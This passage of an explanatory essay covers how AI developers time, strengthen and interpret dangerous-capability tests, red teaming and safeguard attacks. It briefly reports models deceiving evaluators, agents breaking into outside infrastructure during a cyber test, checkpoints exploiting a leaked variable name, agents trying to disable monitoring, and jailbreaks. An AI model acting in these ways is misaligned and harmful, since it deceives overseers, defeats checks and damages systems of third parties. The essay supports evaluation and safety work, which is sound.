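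A sudden jump in the model's scores would make this schedule too slow. Suppose that between weeks 8 and 16 the model learns to detect and undo its own mistakes, and this one skill lets it solve many more of the tasks. The fourth checkpoint then scores 75% instead of 55%. The model crossed the line at some point in those eight weeks, but the experts, hired on schedule, will not finish until week 21. By then it will have been over the line for five to thirteen weeks.

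To guard against this, the laboratory could run the automated tasks on a new checkpoint every week and keep the experts under contract. It would then see a jump within a week and have expert findings about two weeks later. It could also lower the alert line to 50%, which would trigger the alert in week 12, more than eight weeks before the forecast reaches 60%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends safety margins in thresholds because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

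### Ability gained after pretraining

The laboratory's calculation counts doublings of compute in a single run. But developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability without a new pretraining run. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, and IT之家 gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
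|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their ability scores differ by 22 points. The difference is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

Reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause of the speed-up. Epoch AI, the research group whose public index is the basis for Anthropic's, found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. But developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and longer written reasoning in the same few months, so Epoch AI cannot cleanly separate their effects. One of its four measures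 showed no speed-up. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training may not have focused on.

Reinforcement learning on the invented laboratory's third checkpoint could add the missing 0.73 by itself. The model would then reach the alert line in about week 8 plus the length of that training, while a schedule based on pretraining compute still showed three months to go. The laboratory therefore also needs to test after each substantial round of reinforcement learning.

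### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

In the November 2026 essay, Pachocki proposed a much bigger role for loss. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. One example is a successor to the tools that now monitor models' written reasoning. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea.

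Loss is attractive because it is a general measure. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so a fall in loss could warn of abilities nobody has thought to test for. Developers need such a warning, since most of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. Loss also falls when algorithms improve, which a limit on compute would not capture.

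Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of loss as a measure, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Companies use different test data, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and it misses progress after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, since some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, ever smaller improvements in loss will represent larger gains in ability.

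The first weakness looks fixable. Companies split text into tokens differently, and a longer token is harder to guess. Suppose two models compress the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, with a total loss of 225. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.13. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens gives them the same score. Microsoft avoided the problem by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test set with the same tokens. It reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

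The gap after pretraining is much more serious. A limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In his 4 December reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve but argued that loss alone makes a poor limit, because companies could manipulate it once it became a target. He argued that they might also turn to heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks run after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

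In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain that a company could manipulate its perplexity score by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would then assign each Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry that companies would keep inventing better training methods without using them, then catch up very quickly if the limit lapsed. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Even so, they support the proposal as a first standard that companies could later extend.

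There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about relying on perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of language models, a highly confident model will also have some inputs that it probably gets wrong with almost no increase in its perplexity. This is possible because log-perplexity is the average loss per token. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a model that gives the one decisive token a probability of only 1% adds less than 0.0005 to its log-perplexity.

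Most of these objections are weaker if developers use loss only to decide when to test. A company gains little by manipulating a number that only triggers testing, and it can add a second trigger to cover reinforcement learning. If developers used loss as a limit, they would also need the other measurements that Pachocki mentions but does not specify, and the limit would depend heavily on them.

### The copy that gets tested

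Each test applies to only one copy of the model, however well the developer times it. Early copies are awkward to test because they follow instructions badly. The Forum warns that testers may learn little from running a benchmark on a model that has not yet had fine-tuning, the further training that makes it useful as an assistant. Poor instruction-following can also distort a forecast. If the invented laboratory's first checkpoint could really solve 25% of the tasks, but lost a fifth of those by misreading instructions, its true log-odds were −1.10. The first step in log-odds then shrinks from 0.54 to 0.25, and the measured scores formed a straight line only by coincidence. The laboratory can reduce the problem by giving every checkpoint the same short fine-tuning before the test, which is part of elicitation.

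Even a late checkpoint can differ from the released model, because the developer usually keeps training while the testers work. That training can add capabilities as easily as it can improve safety. In 2025 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic trained the model further to make it safer before releasing it, so Apollo's findings were about a version the public never used.

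Little public evidence shows how much checkpoints of the same model usually differ in ability. dprkay (2026) guessed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two unreleased Anthropic models were other checkpoints of public ones, because their dates matched. They differed from the public models by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the capability index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. This is one forum user's reading of a chart, and checkpoints with similar average scores could still differ greatly in a single skill such as hacking.

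Short test windows make the mismatch harder to fix. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, leaving about seven months for testing and safety work. By April 2025, the Forum was estimating that a bottleneck assessment would take a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive their copy of the model. Automation accounts for some of the difference, and the seven months covered much more than capability tests. But two weeks leaves little time to repeat expert work if the model changes on day ten.

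The Forum suggests allowing extra time in the schedule, or putting strong safeguards in place early and finishing the tests during a limited release. For a model that has shown a large jump in capability, it suggests giving only essential staff access until the safeguards are ready. A developer can also rerun the automated tests on the final copy, which takes days, and call the experts back if the scores have changed, though this misses any changes the automated tests can't detect.

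## Running automated evaluations at full strength

In week 16, the invented laboratory has its fourth checkpoint, which it expected to score 55% on the cyber suite. A quick run would produce a score within a day, but criminals with access to the model would spend months trying to improve its performance, so the laboratory has to try as well. This work, which developers call *elicitation*, includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, allowing more computation and training the model further.

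OpenAI tries to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model. Its framework calls for testing with the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software available at the time. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, it also fine-tunes the model before testing, because attackers could do the same.

### Getting past refusals

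Released models refuse many dangerous requests, and graders normally mark a refusal as a failure, so a low score can reflect refusals rather than inability. Developers therefore test a *helpful-only variant*, a version that rarely refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made one from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it was preparing to publish. OpenAI added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on general benchmarks.

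The Frontier Model Forum considers this good practice because even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safety training) or basic fine-tuning.

A developer without such a variant can count every refusal as a success. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% with refusals counted as successes, against an indicative threshold of 80%.

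The two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 questions, and Astra would have to answer ten of them correctly to reach the threshold. If it got them right as often as the questions it answered (38 of 44), it would score 86%. If it could only guess among the four options, it would score about 70%. Testing a helpful-only variant could show whether Astra reaches the threshold, and OpenAI reports results from such a variant on its biology tests for the higher, Critical level.

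The extra training can also make a model slightly worse. One of those tests asks the model to predict how mutations change a protein's function. Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only variant 0.35, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI uses the better of the two results, which seems sensible when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

### Tools, budget and grading

The model also needs a *scaffold*, the program that lets it act in steps. The scaffold runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. When the record becomes too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold replaces the oldest steps with a summary.

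The laboratory gives the helpful-only variant of its model a command line, common hacking tools and up to 20 million tokens per task. The model can submit any number of answers, and the scaffold reports whether each is correct. This is fairly realistic for hacking, since an intruder can usually see whether an attack worked.

The staff tune the prompts and scaffold on separate practice tasks. If they tuned them on the 200 test tasks, they would fit the set-up to those particular tasks and overestimate the model's capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute keeps the two sets apart for this reason, as its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains.

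A program can grade the laboratory's tasks, but open-ended answers need a human expert or a second model that follows an expert's marking guide. The institute checks these automatic graders against human scores.

The staff must then read the transcripts, because a task can be broken or the model can cheat. If ten of the 200 tasks were impossible because somebody had set up a network wrongly, a model that solved 104 would have a score of 55% on the valid tasks, compared with 52% on the full set. Transcripts also show whether a failure is easy to fix. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the model misunderstood time limits, wasted time on slow commands and abandoned promising approaches too soon. A better scaffold might fix some of these problems.

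Cheating inflates a model's score. Wallace and colleagues gave their model web access, so it could have looked up published solutions to its hacking challenges. They used another model to list the websites that carried solutions, then blocked all of those sites, along with most pages that named the challenge or contained its answer. They saw no cheating after that.

A model with hacking tools and few refusals may also attack the test itself. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

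### What more computation recovers

Even a clean score is only a lower bound on ability. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens or lacked the right tool. The model may also have failed on purpose, which needs separate checks.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a small token budget can hide. Working mainly at the AI Security Institute, they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs at every task, and in half of them it learned whether each submitted answer was correct. The gains, averaged over the models, varied enormously:

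| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Increase | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78-fold | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10-fold | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4-fold | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9-fold | 0.3 |
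| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625-fold | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens not helping. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed a lot between models.

Results on hacking tasks were more like those in mathematics. The institute had also run ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. To see whether a model had reached its limit, McFadyen and colleagues compared its scores at the full budget and at half of it, and divided the difference by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. This gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens at the current pace, and they treated anything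 below one point as weak growth. All ten models were still above that threshold, so even 50 million tokens gave only a lower bound on what the models could do.

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks, with the best submission scoring between 6 and 17 points higher than the first. They added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 without it. Splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of that exam's questions that a model solved at least once from 42% to 61%. The same split added only three points on FrontierMath, because each attempt needs a long run to make progress.

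Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A developer that keeps the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

### What better scaffolds and further training recover

Better prompts and scaffolds are often the easiest improvements to try, but their effect is hard to predict. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, METR has shown that on some agent tasks, scores vary much more with elicitation than with model version. Comparisons between models therefore need care. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that if two teams test two models, each with its own best scaffold, the result partly measures the scaffolds.

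Fine-tuning costs more but can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to simulate an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. Scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. The gains came partly from removing refusals and partly from greater ability.

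For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on those, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Removing refusals couldn't raise the scores because the original model had never refused these tasks. Web access didn't help much either, as the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

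Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions from another model, letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps, and running many attempts. None of these added more than four points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once.

That estimate comes from a formula for the percentage of challenges solved within *k* attempts:

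100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* measures how much new attempts differ from earlier ones. If *α* is 1, attempts are independent, and a model with a 20% chance each time would exceed a 75% success rate after seven attempts. gpt-oss needed hundreds of attempts, which suggests that it mostly kept failing at the same challenges. An attacker could run 367 attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably get caught doing so on a live network.

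So fine-tuning helped most where the model had been refusing, and hardly at all where OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent. Fine-tuning could easily matter more for an early checkpoint that hasn't had that training. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Correcting the laboratory's score

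The laboratory's fourth checkpoint solves 104 of the 200 tasks, or 52%. If those tasks are a random sample of the many that the staff could have written, the 95% sampling margin is

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) = 0.069,

or about 7 points. The upper end is 59%, just under the 60% alert line. A laboratory that corrected only for sampling error would conclude that the model had stayed below the line.

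This margin covers luck in the choice of tasks, but not weak elicitation. Suppose the laboratory thinks a determined attacker could get another 8 points out of the model. Adding these to the upper end of the sampling margin gives a cautious figure of 67%, well over the line. The best estimate is the measured 52% plus 8 points, or 60%, which is exactly on the line.

Any allowance above about one point takes the upper figure past 60%, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the laboratory makes an allowance at all. The sampling margin might also be too small. If the 200 tasks came from only 20 practice networks, a model that understood one network would tend to solve several of that network's ten tasks. With a correlation of 0.2 between tasks in the same network, the margin would grow to about 12 points, and the upper figure would be 64% even without an allowance.

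One way to estimate the 8 points is to have a separate team spend a month on an earlier checkpoint, with a better scaffold and fine-tuning on practice tasks. Suppose this raises the third checkpoint's score from 42% to 50%, because it solves 20 new tasks and fails 4 that it used to solve. The 8-point gain has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. Even the low end, 3 points, would put the fourth checkpoint over the line.

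The laboratory can also measure how fast the score is still rising as the token budget grows. If the fourth checkpoint solved 99 tasks at half its budget and 104 at the full budget, it is gaining about 8 points per tenfold increase in tokens. An allowance of 8 points would then cover an attacker with ten times the laboratory's token budget, but not one who also had better tools. Because newer models tend to make better use of large budgets, an allowance measured on the third checkpoint may be too small for the fourth.

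Neither estimate covers techniques that nobody has invented yet. The Forum suggests adding a margin for future improvements, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time. The laboratory could estimate this margin by testing last year's model with this year's scaffold. If the model scores 6 points higher than it did last year, the laboratory might add 6 points for the coming year, or repeat the test after a few months. This margin is much less certain than the others, but leaving it out means assuming that elicitation won't improve after release.

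A small allowance benefits the developer, which avoids expert testing, delays and the cost of stronger safeguards, while most of the harm from a missed ability would fall on other people. Still, there is an argument for a small allowance, because the laboratory set its 60% line using security professionals who presumably had limited time and no team working to improve their scores. With more time they would have done better, and the line would have been higher. The laboratory should probably redo that comparison under more generous conditions rather than drop the allowance. In any case, it should choose the method before anyone sees the score, because staff who saw a score of 52% would know which allowance would let them release the model on time.

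### Arguing for an upper bound

Developers have often argued that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. This *inability argument* requires an upper bound on the model's ability, which no test provides directly. Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

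A developer can still make a reasonable case about what a particular attacker could do over a limited period. It would have to show that its staff tried harder than the attacker could, that further effort had stopped raising the score, and that the model's remaining failures came from a lack of ability. Comparison with a stronger model can also help. Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this fine-tuning, and the company published the weights.

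The comparison is fairly persuasive because OpenAI put more skill and money into misusing the model than most attackers could. But any mistake in the earlier judgement of o3 would carry over to the comparison.

For the invented laboratory, the case would fail at the second step, because the score is still rising with more tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the five criminals could buy 5 billion tokens with their $50,000, enough for 250 runs at the laboratory's limit of 20 million tokens per run. Unless the laboratory tests at something like that scale, it can't say that it has tried harder than they could.

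### When the test itself wears out

All these corrections depend on the tasks still measuring capability. A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the highest achievable score that the test no longer distinguishes between them. It is *contaminated* when the model has seen the tasks or their answers in training.

OpenAI's biology suite for Astra shows how quickly this can happen. Four tests serve as indicators for the High level. Their indicative thresholds come from the performance of human experts:

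| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds and, as a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High. Leaked answers probably don't explain the pattern, since the only test it failed uses published protocols. OpenAI thinks the last two tests in the table may be saturated or close to it, and is considering retiring both.

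A test can be saturated even when a model scores only 48%, because some questions may have wrong or disputed answers, in which case no model can reach 100%. Refusals also affect the results. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, which raised its adjusted scores, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps to safety training rather than greater ability. The adjusted score is therefore a poor way to compare models, though it is a safe upper estimate for a single model.

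OpenAI also dropped a test because its design was faulty. The model received five candidate proteins and had to find the ones that would bind to a target. Only one ever did, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some checkpoints inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". A model that knew this could pick one at random and be right 20% of the time, not far below the 30% threshold. The final version of Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor. The newer model seems unlikely to know less biology, so the low score is also hard to trust.

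For the Critical level, OpenAI replaced two tests with three that use unpublished laboratory data, which models can't have memorised. Astra stayed below the indicative threshold on all three, and on a fourth test that OpenAI kept. OpenAI said these thresholds were difficult to set. They are much less solid than those for the High level, because OpenAI based them mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

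Cyber tests have become saturated even faster. When Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025, it used a single benchmark of 40 challenges, and it has had to keep adding harder ones. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a statement in Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months". By spring 2026, the AI Security Institute's suite could no longer measure the newest models. The institute estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. The Decoder reported that these estimates became very uncertain for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both models had saturated the suite.

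A saturated test can make models look equal when they aren't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability, since GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. But if both models solve nearly everything in a test, equal scores are weak evidence of which one could carry out the harder attack.

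### What developers did next

OpenAI reached this point with Astra in August 2026, when its preliminary evaluations could no longer rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It strengthened its safeguards and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it gathered more evidence.

Part of that evidence came from a new version of ExploitBench, which OpenAI built from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 to check Astra's perfect score on the original. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. Memorisation may explain part of Astra's fall from 100%, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. With only 20 flaws, the sampling margin on Astra's score is roughly 21 points either way. The transcripts were more informative than the score because they showed that Astra had found and used two previously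 unknown flaws, which is much closer to the wording of the Critical threshold than solving any number of exercises.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic instead compared the model with others it had already assessed, and added two newer cyber benchmarks to its existing three. Opus 5 was better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Mythos 5, especially at turning flaws into working attacks. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8.

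Comparing a model with a stronger one is quick and doesn't require a test that can prove inability, but it doesn't work for a developer's most capable model, because there is no stronger one to compare it with. The developer can instead build harder tests, but each takes time to write and may be useful for only a few months. It can also assume that the model has the ability and protect it accordingly, which is safer but makes the threshold depend on how quickly the tests stop being useful.

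## Using internal red teams and human trials

The invented laboratory's fourth checkpoint solved 52% of the cyber tasks. An allowance for better elicitation puts it exactly on the 60% alert line, so the score is largely inconclusive. The experts whom the laboratory began to hire in week 15 arrive in week 19, and they could do either of two jobs called red teaming. They could find out what the model can do, or they could attack the safeguards around it, such as its refusals and the *classifiers* (smaller models that screen requests and answers).

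A developer that confuses testing a model's capabilities with testing its safeguards can misread the results. If testers get no dangerous help from a well-guarded model, the safeguards may have stopped them, so the testers have learned little about what the model can do. A flaw in the safeguards does little harm for now if the model has no dangerous capabilities.

### Probing for what the model can do

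Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early biology project in which leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months with Anthropic's model. The experts and Anthropic's staff first worked out which information is dangerous, how pieces of it combine to cause harm, and how often a model would have to get them right. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products, but they still had to learn to jailbreak the model, so they were partly testing its safeguards as well as its knowledge. They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level, though it did so rarely in most areas and more often in some. Anthropic concluded that the risk was probably small but could become real within two to three years.

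Helpful-only variants have since made it easier to separate the jobs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, describes experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence who mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot that could search the web and use research tools. Each expert developed a catastrophic scenario with the model, then rated uplift and feasibility. Uplift ranges from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts in the world could provide. Feasibility ranges from 0, for a plan with fundamental errors, to 3, for one that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes.

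The biologists gave a median uplift of 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave a 4. With so few people, one tester's patience or skill at prompting could change the results. Zhang also points out in a master's project that red-team results are sensitive to who takes part and what resources they have. Even so, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* observes that Anthropic relied mostly on weaknesses seen in red teaming when it judged that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rarest weapons specialists.

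The testers' comments are more useful than their ratings. They reported that the model's answers were too optimistic at first, presented guesses as figures, and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. People who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. An expert's success with the model may therefore overstate what a novice could do. In another Anthropic trial, the company's STEM fellows, who are not weapons specialists, used the model to try to design an agent, and graders rated their plans only marginally feasible.

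### Attacking the safeguards

Red teams that test a model's safeguards need to attack the version that the public will use. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Mythos to vetted users and as Fable, with stricter safeguards, to everyone else, so these testers need to target Fable. Before Fable 5 was released in June 2026, an internal red team and outsiders in a bug bounty programme (which pays people for the flaws they find) spent more than 1,000 hours on it. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic described breaking the cyber safeguards on the two models as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

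According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), testers usually record each prompt with the model's response, the area of risk, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. For an attack on safeguards, it would also help to record how long the attack took to find and how good the model's answers were afterwards, since a jailbreak that degrades the model's answers is less of a threat.

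Internal teams usually test first because they know the early test results, can handle company secrets, and can tell outside testers where to concentrate. Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off in when to test. Testing an early version without safeguards gives the developer time to respond, but the findings may be out of date by release. If testers wait for the finished product, they see exactly what users will see, but some users may already have found the same flaws.

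The developer also has to repeat the attack whenever it changes the safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust, but only new attacks can show whether the filters still stop the people they should, because the number of blocked requests doesn't measure that.

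### From a score to a finding, and from a finding to a test

The laboratory's experts have two weeks, which isn't enough to examine everything, so they start by looking for a pattern in which tasks the model solved. Suppose that half of the 200 tasks run on networks with monitoring software. The model solved 80 of the 100 tasks without monitoring and 24 of the 100 with it. It can clearly move through a network, so the experts spend their time testing whether it can do so unnoticed.

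The staff soon see that the model repeats searches, which sets off alarms, because the scaffold's summaries leave out which machines it has examined. When they give the model a notes file, it gets noticeably further. This finding is as much about elicitation as about hacking, and no score would have revealed it. The staff add the notes file to the scaffold and write 20 new monitored tasks in which keeping track of earlier steps matters. They run these on every later checkpoint but report them separately from the original 200 to keep old and new scores comparable.

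OpenAI has published a case in which a finding by human testers became a test. People testing spoken conversation with GPT-4o noticed that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues recount that OpenAI wanted the assistant to keep to its preset voices. The company used the testers' data to build safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the speech departs from the reference voice, so it could check for the problem with little effort.

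A single finding can also produce many test items. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the ones testers had used to obtain forbidden images, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each one. Findings about a model's abilities can lead to tests too. After testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI measured whether one model could encode or compress a message for another to decode.

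Once a developer has trained a model to handle the prompts that a red team found, a perfect score on those prompts shows only that the developer has fixed those weaknesses. Keeping some of the prompts out of training helps, as does having people look for new ones.

Experts also have to check the tests. One automated evaluation measures whether a model can design genetic material that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. But the grader can pass designs that would not work and reject some valid approaches, and Anthropic plans to retire the evaluation.

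### What automated red teaming adds and misses

Part of this work can now be done without people through automated red teaming, in which one model writes the attacks and another often judges the answers. This method can test far more cases than human testers could, and it can follow a conversation through many turns. In a November 2026 paper, described by Business Standard, Anthropic recommends having a model play the user and adapt to each reply, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. In one example, a user asks for help finding a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless by itself, but the conversation gradually reveals a romance scam.

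OpenAI has similarly tested safeguards against the model itself, using recorded and simulated incidents to check its monitoring systems. These included attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitoring.

The judge is a weak point. Anthropic found that model judges can overlook harmful information and rate longer answers and models from their own company more highly. A judge may also pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. When harmful answers are rare, even a good judge leaves people with a lot to read. Suppose 20 of 100,000 simulated conversations contain serious help with an attack, and the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 16 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, and miss four real cases, probably the subtle ones, which matter most.

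Automated attackers also tend to produce variations on what their designers gave them. In OpenAI's DALL-E 3 work, people found the gaps, then used models to generate more examples of them. A stronger attacking model may well find new kinds of attack by itself, but neither it nor the judge can determine whether a plausible laboratory plan would work in practice. Human testers are running into the same limit. Ahmad and colleagues expected that as models improved, people would need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is.

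### Sixty failures

In their second week, the laboratory's experts give the model the complete task, which is to take control of a realistic company network, starting from one compromised machine and with monitoring switched on. Half of the laboratory's 20 security professionals passed this exercise. The model makes 60 attempts, each with up to 50 million tokens, and fails every time.

If the attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of success, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

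*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit of 5%, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds in no more than about one attempt in 20.

This sounds reassuring until one considers how often an attacker could try. At the assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt costs up to $500, and the five criminals' $50,000 would pay for 100. If each attempt had a 4.9% chance, they would succeed at least once with a probability of

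1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰⁰ = 0.993,

or more than 99%. The true rate could be much lower than the upper bound, of course. But suppose the laboratory had no idea of the rate beforehand and considered every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 60 failures, it should still give the criminals about a 62% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries.

To show with the same 95% confidence that the criminals' chance of any success is below 10%, the laboratory would need about 2,840 failures and no successes, which would cost $1.4 million. In general, it would need about 28 times as many failed attempts as the attacker can make. Few developers will do that with full-length attacks. *It was in the system card*, by onyxdigital, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 5. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on a simulated company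 network, and the model took over the whole network in 8 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts were enough to prove the ability, but if all ten had failed, the upper bound on the model's success rate per attempt would still have been 26%.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the danger may be smaller or larger than the formula predicts. A model tends to fail the same way each time. If it cannot get past a certain kind of monitoring, the hundredth try will fail like the first, and the 99% figure is far too high. A real company may also notice early attempts and lock the criminals out, or the police may find them.

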